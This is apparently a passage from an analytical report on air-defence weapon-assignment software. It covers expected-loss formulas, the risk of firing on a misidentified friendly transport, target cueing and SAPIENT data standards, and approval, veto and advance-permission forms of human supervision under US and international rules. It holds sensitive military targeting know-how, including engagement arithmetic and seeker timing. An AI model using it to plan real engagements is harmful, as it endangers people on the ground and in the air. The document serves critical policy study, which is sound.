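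Approximate methods remain useful when threats keep appearing or when several units have to agree on a plan over a poor radio link. The most common one is the "best pairing first" rule from the example. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) adapts it for weapons that coordinate with little communication. Hosein and Athans prove that a rule of this kind finds the best plan if the weapons are interchangeable and each extra shot at a threat adds less than the one before. The rule failed in the example because A and B were not interchangeable.

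An even simpler rule, spreading the shots evenly across the threats, can do well if the defence can fire, see what it has hit and fire again. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) analyses a defence that does this in rounds. An even spread is the best policy when all the threats are equally hard to hit. When some are harder to hit than others, it needs at most a fixed number of rounds more than the best policy to clear them, provided there are enough weapons for the number of threats. This is encouraging for human supervision, because a person can check "one missile each" at a glance. But clearing the threats quickly doesn't guarantee that the most valuable places are protected, so an even spread could still be a poor plan when one city matters much more than another.

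### When the bomber is a friendly aircraft

If the "bomber" is a friendly transport aircraft that the software has misidentified, the values and probabilities in the calculation are the same, so the software makes the same proposal.

| Plan | Expected loss by the formula | Actual expected loss from the drone | Chance of shooting down the friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at the drone, B at the "bomber" | 4.2 | 1.2 | 70% |
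| A at the "bomber", B at the drone | 5.8 | 4.8 | 90% |
| Both at the "bomber" | 6.3 | 6.0 | 97% |
| Both at the drone | 10.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| A at the drone, B held back | 11.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

The formula still ranks the first plan highest, although that plan will probably kill everyone on board the friendly transport. There are nine possible plans, including those that hold back one or both weapons, and the formula ranks the four that spare the transport below the other five. A better optimiser wouldn't help, because it would only find the same plan sooner.

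Reducing a threat's value when its identity is uncertain may not stop the software from proposing to fire at it. Roux and van Vuuren's probability model makes this reduction by including the probability that the aircraft is hostile. Suppose the software gives the "bomber" only a 10 per cent probability of being hostile, which reduces its value from 10 to 1. Firing B at it still gives the lowest expected loss, 1.5, compared with 1.96 for firing both weapons at the drone. The formula includes the benefit of shooting down a hostile aircraft but not the harm of shooting down a friendly one. Roux and van Vuuren's derivation mentions fratricide only in the sense of a friendly aircraft destroying a place that it should be protecting, and it treats the probability of that as negligible.

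The missing penalty for shooting down a friendly aircraft is easy to add in principle. Suppose it is 100. Firing B then gains 0.7 × 10 = 7 if the aircraft is hostile and loses 0.7 × 100 = 70 if it is friendly. The shot is therefore worth taking only if the aircraft is at least 91 per cent likely to be hostile. In the earlier example of 100 tracks, an aircraft flagged by two independent checks was hostile 93 per cent of the time, which would just justify the shot. If the second check merely repeated the first in one case out of ten, the figure was 84 per cent, and the shot would do more harm than good on average.

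Armed forces usually guard against misidentification outside the formula, through identification rules and orders such as weapons tight. That separation is defensible, but it means that a person who approves the plan because the screen calls it "optimal" has not checked for the most serious possible mistake. The approval can prevent that mistake only if the person also looks at evidence of the aircraft's identity, such as a missing IFF reply or a flight plan that matches the track.

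### What the person approving the plan would need to see

If the software shows only its recommended plan, the operator can't see how close the choice was. In the example, the recommended plan has an expected loss of 4.2 and the runner-up 5.8, a fairly comfortable margin. But this assumes that weapon B has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the bomber, and if the true figure is below 54 per cent, the runner-up is better. An operator who knows that B has performed badly that week could take this into account, but only if the screen shows both plans and the assumed probability.

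Such probabilities hold under particular conditions. In a US Air Force experiment, for example, software did not account for cloud when it proposed a weapon. The formula also multiplies the survival probabilities, which assumes that shots fail independently. On that assumption, two shots that each have a 70 per cent chance of destroying the target should together destroy it 91 per cent of the time, but if both rely on the same faulty track, both will probably miss.

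The standard formula gives an unfired weapon no value, so software that uses it will propose any shot that reduces the expected loss even slightly. If only the drone is approaching, weapon A leaves an expected loss of 1.2, and adding weapon B reduces it to 0.96. Whether that reduction justifies using a missile depends on whether another raid is coming and when more missiles will be delivered. Hosein and Athans describe earlier work that instead sets the most damage the defence will accept, then finds the fewest weapons needed to stay within that limit.

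The formula also has no term for where the wreckage falls. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in 20 seconds, so a short delay can move the interception from open sea to a town. Engineers could add a penalty for firing over populated areas, but someone would have to decide how many points to deduct for a risk to people on the ground.

Combining all of this into one number would hide those decisions again. According to *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment*, assignment software typically uses a single criterion. Lötter and van Vuuren (2016), in *A tri-objective, dynamic weapon assignment model for surface-based air defence*, propose a model with three. With several criteria, often no single plan is best on all of them, so the software can show the officer a few plans that each do better on one criterion and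 worse on another. In the bomber and drone example, the best plan with one missile is to fire A at the bomber, which leaves an expected loss of 7.0. A second missile reduces this to 4.2. An officer can more easily judge whether a reduction of 2.8 points is worth a second missile than whether a plan is "optimal".

Explanations can help with the comparison. *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control* (Irandoust and Benaskeur) describes a naval system that first assesses whether a ship can engage each threat, then uses the findings as arguments for its recommendation. An ordinary optimiser can also support useful explanations. If an officer asks why weapon A is not assigned to the bomber, the answer is that the swap would gain 2.0 there but lose 3.6 at the drone. That explanation is reliable because it uses the numbers that produced the plan.

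*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a language model to assign weapons as a battle develops. The model can give a reason for its plan in plain English, but that reason may have little to do with how it arrived at the plan. Other software can calculate the plan's expected loss and compare it with that of the best possible plan, so a crew can check the plan. This check won't catch a friendly aircraft mislabeled as an enemy bomber, because both programs use the same label.

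Designers also disagree about how the software's ranking should relate to the operator's own. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence report, envisages officers considering the software's options alongside their own ranking. Roux and van Vuuren argued in 2008 that threat evaluation software would sell only if it confirmed what operators already thought. Many operators were set in their ways, and most of those in South Africa had only recently started using such advanced systems. But software tuned to match operators' opinions is poorly suited to catching their mistakes. The Australian arrangement provides a real check if officers rank the threats themselves before looking at the screen.

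Roux and van Vuuren describe software that repeats the whole calculation and updates its plan whenever the data change or at regular intervals. They give two to four seconds as a typical update time for a medium-range radar. An officer who spends 12 seconds comparing two plans may therefore see three to six updates. Unless the display marks what has changed, the officer may approve a different pairing from the one he or she examined.

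## How target data reaches a weapon

After an officer approves a plan that pairs a weapon with a track, the weapon still has to find the object. The software helps by sending a cue, which is data for pointing a camera or launcher at the target. A cue often goes out before anyone has approved a shot, because turning the camera or launcher early saves time. Cues are easy to confuse with other messages on the same network.

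| | What it contains | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice of something unusual | An operator looks into it |
| Cue | Where the target is and how it is moving | A sensor or weapon turns and searches |
| Recommendation | A proposed action, such as "battery 2 at track 41" | A person accepts, changes or rejects it |
| Fire-control solution | Where to aim and when to shoot in order to hit | The weapon aims and is ready to fire |
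| Order to fire | An instruction to use the weapon | The weapon fires |

The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) sets out a UK Ministry of Defence standard for connecting counter-drone equipment. It distinguishes between detection reports, alerts and tasks, which are commands to a piece of equipment. One task, "look at", cues a camera to turn towards a position. Others tell an *effector*, such as a jammer, to arm or start. Cues and commands to attack are therefore different commands sent in the same type of message, and software generates most tasks by itself. An operator can override the software where an effector may need a person in the loop. The standard allows human control without requiring it, so whether a person approves each shot depends on how a force has set up its system.

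*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, makes a similar distinction. A "semi-autonomous" weapon may track and identify potential targets and cue them to an operator by itself, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

### What a cue contains

Written in words, a cue might be: "Track 41, probably a drone, was 5,000 metres north of the camera and 300 metres up at 14:02:07.3, flying east at 139 metres a second, with a typical position error of 50 metres." The track number links later updates to the same object. The time and velocity let the receiver estimate where the object is now, and the error determines how wide an area to search.

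Many cues are less complete. In Marshall and colleagues' version of the SAPIENT interface control document, a detection report must include a time, an object number and a location, but velocity, error, object type and height are optional. If a sensor omits the height, the receiving software assumes that the object is on the ground. For track 41, that would point the camera 3.4 degrees too low. Dstl's *SAPIENT interface control document* page lists this version as withdrawn in favour of a British Standard.

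The standard's list of classes can separate a military aircraft from a commercial one, but not a friendly one from a hostile one.

### Turning a camera to the target

The software converts the cued position into a direction from the camera, and motors turn the camera to face it. Camera makers call this "slew to cue". Image software then searches the picture, and if it finds an object, the camera follows it and sends back its own reports. With SAPIENT's "look at" task, the camera interrupts its current job, takes a quick look and reports either a detection or "Nothing found". "Nothing found" can mean either that the track is false or that the camera looked in the wrong place.

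A wide camera view makes an object easier to find but harder to recognise. At 5 kilometres, a two-degree view covers a strip about 175 metres across, and a two-metre drone spans about 22 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. A 20-degree view covers about 1,760 metres, but the drone spans only about two pixels. *Time optimal strategy for target acquisition handoffs* (2001) describes the usual compromise, in which a radar locates the aircraft with a fairly large error, a wide-view optical tracker takes over, and a narrow-view one may follow for more detail.

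### A position two seconds old

A drone at 500 km/h moves about 139 metres a second, so a position that is two seconds old is off by about 278 metres. The two-degree camera covers only 87 metres to either side of its aiming point. A drone flying across the view would leave it 0.6 seconds after the position was measured, and would be 190 metres past the edge by the time the camera pointed there. A drone flying straight at the camera would stay in view because its direction from the camera doesn't change.

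Prediction closes most of this gap:

predicted position = last position + velocity × delay

If the estimated speed is wrong by 10 metres a second, the predicted position is off by 20 metres after two seconds, instead of 278. Adding the original error of 50 metres gives 70, which is within the 87 metres. On these figures, the camera can use a cue up to 3.7 seconds old.

The formula assumes that the drone keeps flying straight. A turn matters most when it carries the drone across the view, for example when a drone heading for the camera swings to one side. The sideways distance is roughly

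½ × acceleration × delay²

If the drone turns at three times the acceleration of gravity, it is about 60 metres from its predicted position after two seconds and about 130 metres after three. If the original position was accurate, the drone is still in the picture after two seconds but well outside it after three. The error grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay cuts the error to a quarter. The software can also widen the view or search around the predicted point.

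Some delays are too long for any of this to help. Military Times reports that forces in Ukraine still sometimes pass on operational decisions by chat app or telephone. A drone flying at 500 km/h covers more than 8 kilometres during each minute of delay.

### Why a cue may be too coarse to guide a missile

If a shell takes two seconds to reach the drone, the gun has to aim 278 metres ahead of it. An error of 10 metres a second in the estimated speed, which hardly affected the camera, makes the shell miss by 20 metres. A position that is wrong by several hundred metres would still be accurate enough for sending people to a shelter.

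A missile guided from outside needs a stream of accurate target positions during flight. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995) describes a US Navy network that ships and aircraft use to share radar measurements. NAVSEA, the navy's ship systems command, calls the network a cornerstone of Aegis. The network can support an engagement in two ways, which NAVSEA labels "cued engage" and "engage on remote".

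Another ship's track can tell the firing ship's radar where to look. The radar takes one or several looks, depending on how accurate the other ship's sensor is, and then follows the target itself. Alternatively, the firing ship can guide its missile with the other ship's data and may never detect the target with its own radar. Guiding a missile this way requires closely aligned sensors, very little delay and very frequent updates.

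A cued engagement provides more of a check on the target data than an engagement on remote data. In a cued engagement, a second radar has to find something at the cued position, which is useful evidence that an object is there. It is weaker evidence than an independent detection, because a radar given a position to search can use a lower detection threshold, which lets in more false echoes. When the ship fires on remote data, its own radar may provide no check at all. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* calls remote engagement "essentially transparent" to the operators, meaning that it hardly changes their work. This makes the system easier to use, but it also means operators can more easily overlook that all the evidence comes from elsewhere. If they have time, they can call up a display of which sensors are contributing to a track.

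### When the camera follows the wrong object

Suppose a hostile drone and a friendly one are flying 120 metres apart, and the cue for the hostile one has a typical error of 50 metres along the line between them. The cued position will be closer to the friendly drone about 12 per cent of the time. Software that picks the object nearest the cued position will then follow the friendly drone and label it as the hostile track.

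This mistake is hard to see on a screen because the camera holds the wrong drone steadily in the middle of the picture, under the right track number. An operator who is asked "is this a drone?" will correctly answer yes without checking which drone it is. Comparing the object's movement with the track is a better test. If the track is moving at 139 metres a second and the object in the picture at 20, they are different objects. But this test can't distinguish between two drones flying side by side at the same speed.

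### When a label arrives without its doubts

Sensors increasingly analyse their own data and send only summaries, such as tracks and classifications. The British government's guide *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing* lists this as a benefit because it saves network capacity, but also warns that AI in the sensors can produce false alarms and inconsistencies. Unless the sensor sends more, the receiver gets its conclusion but little of the evidence behind it.

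Marshall and colleagues' format allows a sensor to report "Air Vehicle" with no figure for how likely that is. Even if the sensor sends a figure, the operator may not see it. In projectqai's documentation for Hydris, a program that receives SAPIENT messages, the classification becomes a symbol and a label, while confidence is listed as an input to filtering. If such a filter let through everything above 60 per cent, an object at 61 per cent and one at 99 could look the same on the map. In the earlier example of the misidentified transport aircraft, firing was worthwhile only if the aircraft was at least 91 per cent likely to be hostile, which an officer can't judge from a symbol and a label alone.

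Passing on the percentage helps only if the receiver knows what it measures. One manufacturer's 98 per cent may be the classifier's preference among three classes, as with the weather balloon, while another's may come from field tests. Operators could also misread a word. In SAPIENT, a sensor should report "Unknown" when it has ruled out every listed class for an object, but an operator could easily think this means the sensor couldn't classify it.

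The format also has optional fields for better evidence. A report can include a link to a picture, and a combined track can list the detections behind it. A crew could use that list to find out whether two reports of a drone came from two sensors or from the same sensor twice.

### When launch is the last human decision

When an interceptor homes in using its own AI, as in the Dutch test, a person chooses a track, and the interceptor's software then selects which object in front of it to treat as the target. If the *seeker* (the sensor in the interceptor's nose) starts searching 20 seconds after launch, a drone flying at 500 km/h will have moved almost 2.8 kilometres by then, and another aircraft may have entered the area.

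The Department of Defense counts a weapon that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous only if the crew follows procedures that maximize the likelihood that, when the seeker switches on, only the chosen targets are in its *acquisition basket*, the area in which it can find a target. This rule is sensible over open sea with one incoming missile, but it is harder to satisfy near an airport, where the crew has to predict the movements of every other aircraft as well as the target's. An update of the directive containing this rule was pending in July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

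A radio link can let the operator abort after launch, but the operator needs a reason to do so. Unless the link also carries a picture from the interceptor, the operator may have only the track that led to the launch, and even with a picture there may be little time to act. If the seeker finds an object at 1,500 metres and the two are closing at 250 metres a second, the operator has to recognise a mistake and send the command, and the interceptor has to receive it and turn away, all within six seconds.

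Someone also has to decide beforehand what the interceptor will do if the link fails. If it continues its attack, no one can stop it, but breaking off lets a hostile drone through.

### Joining equipment from many makers

An engineer at Intelic, whose Nexus software connects equipment from different manufacturers, told Military Times that Europe has over 700 drone manufacturers and that a Ukrainian brigade may have drones from several of them, each with its own screen. Linking ten systems directly to one another takes 45 connections, but only ten if they share a common standard. Britain has adopted SAPIENT as its standard for counter-drone equipment, and NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own. Defence Online (2026) reports that, at an exercise in Romania with around 500 participants, a system using SAPIENT combined radar, camera and other data from several manufacturers' equipment into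 one picture.

Mismatches can still occur under a common standard. The 2023 version of SAPIENT allows heights in metres or feet, angles in degrees or radians, and four definitions of north, including magnetic north and the direction in which the vehicle carrying the sensor is facing. Each device declares its choices when it connects so that software can convert them correctly, but a programming error can still cause a wrong conversion. For example, where magnetic and true north differ by five degrees, software that treats a magnetic bearing as a true one places an object 5 kilometres away about 440 metres to one side of its actual position. Marshall and colleagues' table gives bearings in degrees but describes the error in a bearing as being in metres. At 5 kilometres, an error of "0.5" could therefore mean half a metre or about 44 metres.

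Duplicate tracks are another problem. Some sensors can't link detections of the same object, so they give each detection a new track number. At one detection a second, a single drone gets 60 numbers in a minute, which the receiving software has to combine into one track. Sharing also multiplies false tracks. If each of ten ships produces one false track an hour, every ship on the network may have ten an hour. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* notes that a rate that is tolerable on one ship is often too high for a network, so the system has extra processing to reduce it.

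An aircraft's label can disappear when its track number changes. Suppose an operator checks a flight plan and marks track 41 as friendly. The aircraft passes behind a hill, and a minute later the radar picks it up again as track 58. Unless the software connects the two tracks, track 58 is "unknown", and a crew under a weapons-free order may shoot at it. Labels can also be lost when a data link between units fails, and the crew of the USS Gettysburg had to cope with failed links.

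The navy's network reduces this problem by giving each track the same number on every ship. It also lets one console set the identification rules for the whole group. This prevents one ship from labelling an aircraft "hostile" while another labels it "friendly", but a badly written rule then affects every ship. A captain who sees the aircraft labelled hostile on four other ships may count four independent confirmations, although all five labels come from the same rule and data.

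## Approval, veto and permission given in advance

A wrong label causes a wrong shot only when a person or a program acts on it. People can control that step in three ways:

- *Approval* (human in the loop): the system cannot fire until a person says yes.
- *Veto* (human on the loop): the system fires unless a person stops it in time.
- *Permission in advance*: people set the area, the period and the types of target beforehand, and the system fires within those limits.

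Approval, veto and permission given in advance all place a human decision before the weapon fires. They differ in when the person decides and in what happens if that person is busy, mistaken or out of contact.

### Ten drones and one unidentified aircraft

Suppose ten drones and one larger aircraft are approaching a base that is under a weapons-free order. The software labels the drones hostile. It labels the larger aircraft "unknown" because the aircraft has not answered the IFF signal. The software proposes an interceptor for each of the eleven tracks. The larger aircraft is a friendly transport with a dead transponder. A flight plan on another screen shows that a transport is due, but nobody has matched the plan to the track.

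| | What a person decides | What happens if the person does nothing | Who could prevent the shot at the transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether to fire at each track | Nothing launches. The transport lands and the drones reach the base | The officer at the console, by refusing |
| Veto | Whether to stop any of the shots | All eleven interceptors launch | The officer, by stopping that one shot in time, or the commander who chose this setting |
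| Permission in advance | Where, when and at what the system may fire | The system fires at everything that fits the limits | The people who wrote the limits |

When permission is given in advance, whether the system fires at the transport depends on how the limits are worded. If they cover "objects flying slower than 80 metres a second", the system will not fire at a transport flying at 120, even if no one at the base is awake to intervene, but it will fire if they cover "anything that does not answer IFF".

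Approval and veto can involve the same officer, the same screen and the same amount of attention, and still produce opposite mistakes. Say that the officer makes the right decision in time for 80 per cent of the tracks and does nothing about the rest, and that every interceptor hits. Under approval, two of the ten drones get through on average and the transport is safe. Under veto, no drone gets through, but the transport has a 20 per cent chance of being shot down. In general:

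average harm under approval = share neglected × hostile tracks × harm from one drone getting through

average harm under veto = share neglected × harmless tracks × harm from one wrong shot

The neglected share appears in both lines, so it cancels out. With ten hostile tracks for each harmless one, approval does less harm than veto only if a wrong shot is more than ten times as bad as a drone getting through. In the earlier example of 100 tracks, the software flagged an average of 4.7 hostile tracks and 5.7 harmless ones, so approval does less harm if a wrong shot is more than about 0.8 times as bad as a missed attacker. This partly explains why armed forces accept veto in a mass attack but insist on approval in a mostly peaceful sky.

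The calculation assumes that the officer neglects the same number of tracks under both forms of supervision and never actively makes a wrong choice. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, would make the second assumption false, because an officer who approves whatever the software proposes will also approve the shot at the transport.

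A force can also combine these forms of supervision, for example by letting the system fire at drones unless an operator vetoes it, but requiring an operator's approval before it fires at larger aircraft.

### One approval for a whole plan

Instead of asking the officer about each target separately, the system may show one plan that pairs weapons with all eleven targets and has a single approval button. This is still approval, since nothing launches until someone presses the button. But if ten of the targets are drones and the other is a transport aircraft, an officer who can only accept or reject the whole plan must either fire at the transport or leave the base open to the drones. Letting the officer remove one pairing from the plan would be a simple way to solve this problem.

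Small doubts also add up across a plan. If each of the eleven tracks is 98 per cent likely to be hostile, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eleven are hostile is 0.98¹¹, or about 80 per cent, so about one such plan in five would contain at least one wrong target. Approving the shots one at a time would carry the same risk unless the officer checked each track. The main harm of approving them all with a single button is therefore that it makes those checks less likely.

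The scope of the officer's approval also matters, because the software may recalculate every few seconds. If the approval covers exact pairings of interceptor and target, every change needs new approval. If it covers targets, the software may swap one interceptor for another or fire again at a drone that survived. Layton's design, in which a commander approves targets and types of attack, works roughly like this. If the approval covers only an aim, such as "defend the base against drones", the software may add targets that the officer has never seen. This is permission given in advance, even if the officer gives it by pressing a button labelled "approve".

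Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select its targets, either individually or as a "specific target group". A particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, but a type of aircraft is not. One approval can therefore cover ten drones flying together, and the software may time each shot. The approval does not cover another drone that arrives ten minutes later, even if it is the same model.

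The rule is harder to apply when it is unclear which aircraft belong to the group. If the transport is flying just behind the drones and the software counts it as part of their formation, an approval for "this formation" can allow a shot at the transport, which the officer never meant to select.

### The same words for different arrangements

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to whether a person approves each attack, can veto it or has given permission in advance, because officials use them in different senses. Col. John Ohlund directs a US Air Force team that develops battle management software. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he describes a human "in the loop" as someone who takes part in working out the decision. He says that with a human "on the loop", the computer does triage, sets priorities and makes all the recommendations,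 and the person "will then just make some final decisions".

Under the usual definition, that second arrangement is approval, because the system still waits for a person to say yes. Ohlund uses "on the loop" to describe how much of the preparation the machine does. A reader who knows only the common meaning of the term would conclude that his system fires if nobody objects, but his colleague Lt. Col. Shawn Finney says in the same article that a human will always be the final decision-maker.

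US targeting doctrine instead distinguishes systems by whether a human or AI initiates actions. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military revised the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. It describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and expects later ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Directive 3000.09 uses neither phrase and defines its categories by whether an operator selected the target.

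| Arrangement | Usual term | Ohlund's term | Revised targeting doctrine | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends, a person orders the shot | In the loop | On the loop | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | On the loop | None given | AI initiates, human monitors | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Software fires within set limits, with nobody able to intervene | Out of the loop | None given | Completely autonomous | Autonomous |

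The rows are simplifications, and some systems will fit more than one. Asking what happens when the operator does nothing classifies most systems faster than asking whether the operator is in, on or out of the loop.

A Pentagon official, asked by Bloomberg about the doctrine, said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. US policy does not require the practice the official described, and the department can decide which decisions count as "critical".

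### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09's central rule is that weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule applies to every form of supervision but does not require a particular one. The sentence is unchanged from the 2012 version, and CNAS (2023) calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up the directive's ambiguities.

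It is reasonable to use a flexible word like "appropriate", because a gun that shoots down mortar rounds over a base should not need the same procedure as a missile battery that can reach an airliner 50 kilometres away. The drawback is that people can call almost any arrangement they choose appropriate.

The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its screens must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and have its lawyers review the weapon.

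Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers). This exemption applies only if the targets are *materiel*, or military equipment, and an operator supervises the system. It also covers weapons that are located away from the base they protect but linked to it by a network.

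A veto system firing at the ten drones would probably qualify for the exemption from senior review, but it would still have to meet the human-judgment standard and undergo testing and legal review. The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that fall outside the exemption, but they must pass the senior review unless the deputy secretary waives it for urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, said in January 2023 that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon system, as Breaking Defense reported.

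The exemption covers an operator-supervised weapon only if people can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a gun is wasting ammunition on a flock of birds, stopping it after the first burst is soon enough. But if the first wrong shot hits the transport, a stop button that works only after that shot does not seem to meet the definition.

The US Department of Defense requires a new senior review if an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms change substantially. Supervised defensive systems are exempt from that review, so the department relies on testing when their classifiers are retrained.

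The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. That matters for battle management software, which may label the transport, rank it and pair it with an interceptor without being a weapon itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-run chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The proposal has considerable merit, because an officer's judgment over the final shot may do little good if the decisive mistake happened in a program that nobody reviewed as part of the weapon.

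These rules may already be changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. It calls for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. That definition fits veto at least as well as approval. This section describes the 2023 version of the directive, and an update could change the exemption as well as the standard.

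A draft US defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" by statute and spell out some of what this involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

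None of this would require human approval before every shot, but it would make permission given in advance difficult to justify if no one could stop the system. The register might be the most useful part for air defence, since news of a near miss with a friendly aircraft otherwise tends to stay within the unit.

### The Geneva text and NATO's principles

International rules are less specific. On 5 September 2026, the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons causing excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed on a non-binding text about autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to an international treaty, and the United States sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

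Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes a text that affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and that restricts systems that cannot comply. Approval, veto and well-chosen limits could each meet that requirement. During the final session, states removed references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the scope from all international law to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

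In air defence, losing traceability and explainability may matter more than lacking a rule about who fires the weapon. An officer can judge the transport's "unknown" label only by finding out which sensors and missing replies led to it.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that in November the same states gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" on these weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

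NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. They call for human responsibility, "appropriate human-machine interaction", and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the American directive, they do not specify what counts as "appropriate". They do not require a person to approve each shot, and a crew with a working off switch could satisfy much of the wording while the system fires by itself.

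### The case for each form of supervision

The best argument for approving every shot is that an officer who holds fire on the transport for ten seconds can usually still fire afterwards, whereas a missile already on its way may be impossible to recall. A person can also use information that never enters the software, such as a telephone call from the airfield expecting the transport. If the console or the radio link fails, the system holds fire. Approval also means that somebody has made a decision about this particular aircraft and can be asked to justify it.

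Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, want a binding requirement of meaningful human control. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can press a button without controlling much. Nicole van Rooijen, the coalition's director, said that states had substantially diluted the Geneva text in its last hours. After the November meeting, she warned that delay puts civilians at risk while such weapons are already reaching battlefields.

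*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, applies that criticism to air defence itself. It argues that decades of automation have often left operators with a minimal part in particular decisions to fire. States then cite these long-serving systems as proof that human control is intact, which makes a weak standard normal. Bode and Watts would require operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice. In the example, the officer would need to know that a missing IFF reply is weak evidence, that a transport is due, and that refusing one line of the plan is possible and acceptable.

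This standard is better than counting button presses, but a crew facing a fast missile may be unable to meet it for any single shot. Bode and Watts's argument therefore counts against veto as much as against routine approval, and it gives some support to making the important judgments earlier, when the crew is under less pressure.

Veto is easiest to justify when a large attack is plainly under way. If twenty missiles are approaching a ship, almost every track that the software proposes to engage is hostile, and each one that the crew neglects may kill people on board. If the crew must approve every shot, a slow approval can let a missile through. Under veto, the officer can let the software engage the obvious threats and concentrate on the doubtful tracks. This works only if the display separates the doubtful tracks from the rest and the officer has time to stop a shot.

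Military defenders of delegation go further, with the revised US targeting doctrine arguing that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' AI may require "completely autonomous systems". Their most persuasive point is that holding fire is not always safe, because the people in the barracks also die if the defence waits too long. Directive 3000.09 similarly defines minimising failures as reducing wrongful engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and expressly not as avoiding all risk by never firing.

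But the argument from speed supports automatic fire only when a person has too little time to decide, as with a missile 20 seconds away, so it does not cover an unidentified aircraft that is ten minutes away and could be called on the radio. The doctrine itself states that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but NDTV notes that it does not provide them.

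Supporters of limits set in advance can answer the worries about both speed and empty approvals. Planners have hours to consult lawyers, read flight schedules, close an air corridor and warn neighbouring units. Limits don't depend on an operator staying alert, and they still apply when a radio link fails. The International Committee of the Red Cross bases much of its position on such limits. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and that restricts the others. Since 2021 it has proposed restricting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. It would also confine these weapons to places without civilians and require human supervision with a chance to intervene, so its limits would supplement supervision rather than replace it.

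The longer a commander leaves a permission in force, the more likely it is that a harmless aircraft will stray into the permitted area during that time. If this happens once every 100 hours on average, at random times, the chance of at least one such visit is about 2 per cent during a two-hour permission and about 38 per cent during a two-day permission.

Limits can fail because people write them for the situation they expect. For example, a storm may divert a transport aircraft into a corridor after planners have closed it. A limit must also refer to something that sensors can measure. In practice, "hostile aircraft only" means "tracks that the software labels hostile", so that limit is only as safe as the software's labels.

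### Why drones seem easier to delegate

Shooting at a drone by mistake kills nobody on board and may destroy only a piece of equipment. A drone interceptor also falls outside the Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly. In the arithmetic above, less harm from a wrong shot favours veto over approval. This is a sound reason to delegate more, provided the object really is a drone and shooting it down hurts nobody below.

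The American exemption does not ensure that the first of these conditions is met. It applies to "materiel" targets, a term that in military usage means equipment in general and includes crewed aircraft, so a supervised system can qualify while firing at fighters with pilots inside. Even a rule restricted to uncrewed aircraft would apply to whatever the software classified as uncrewed. The infrared detectors that Lenhard and colleagues tested repeatedly mistook aircraft for drones. If the software makes that mistake with the transport, the system no longer needs human approval to fire at it, even though it is carrying passengers.

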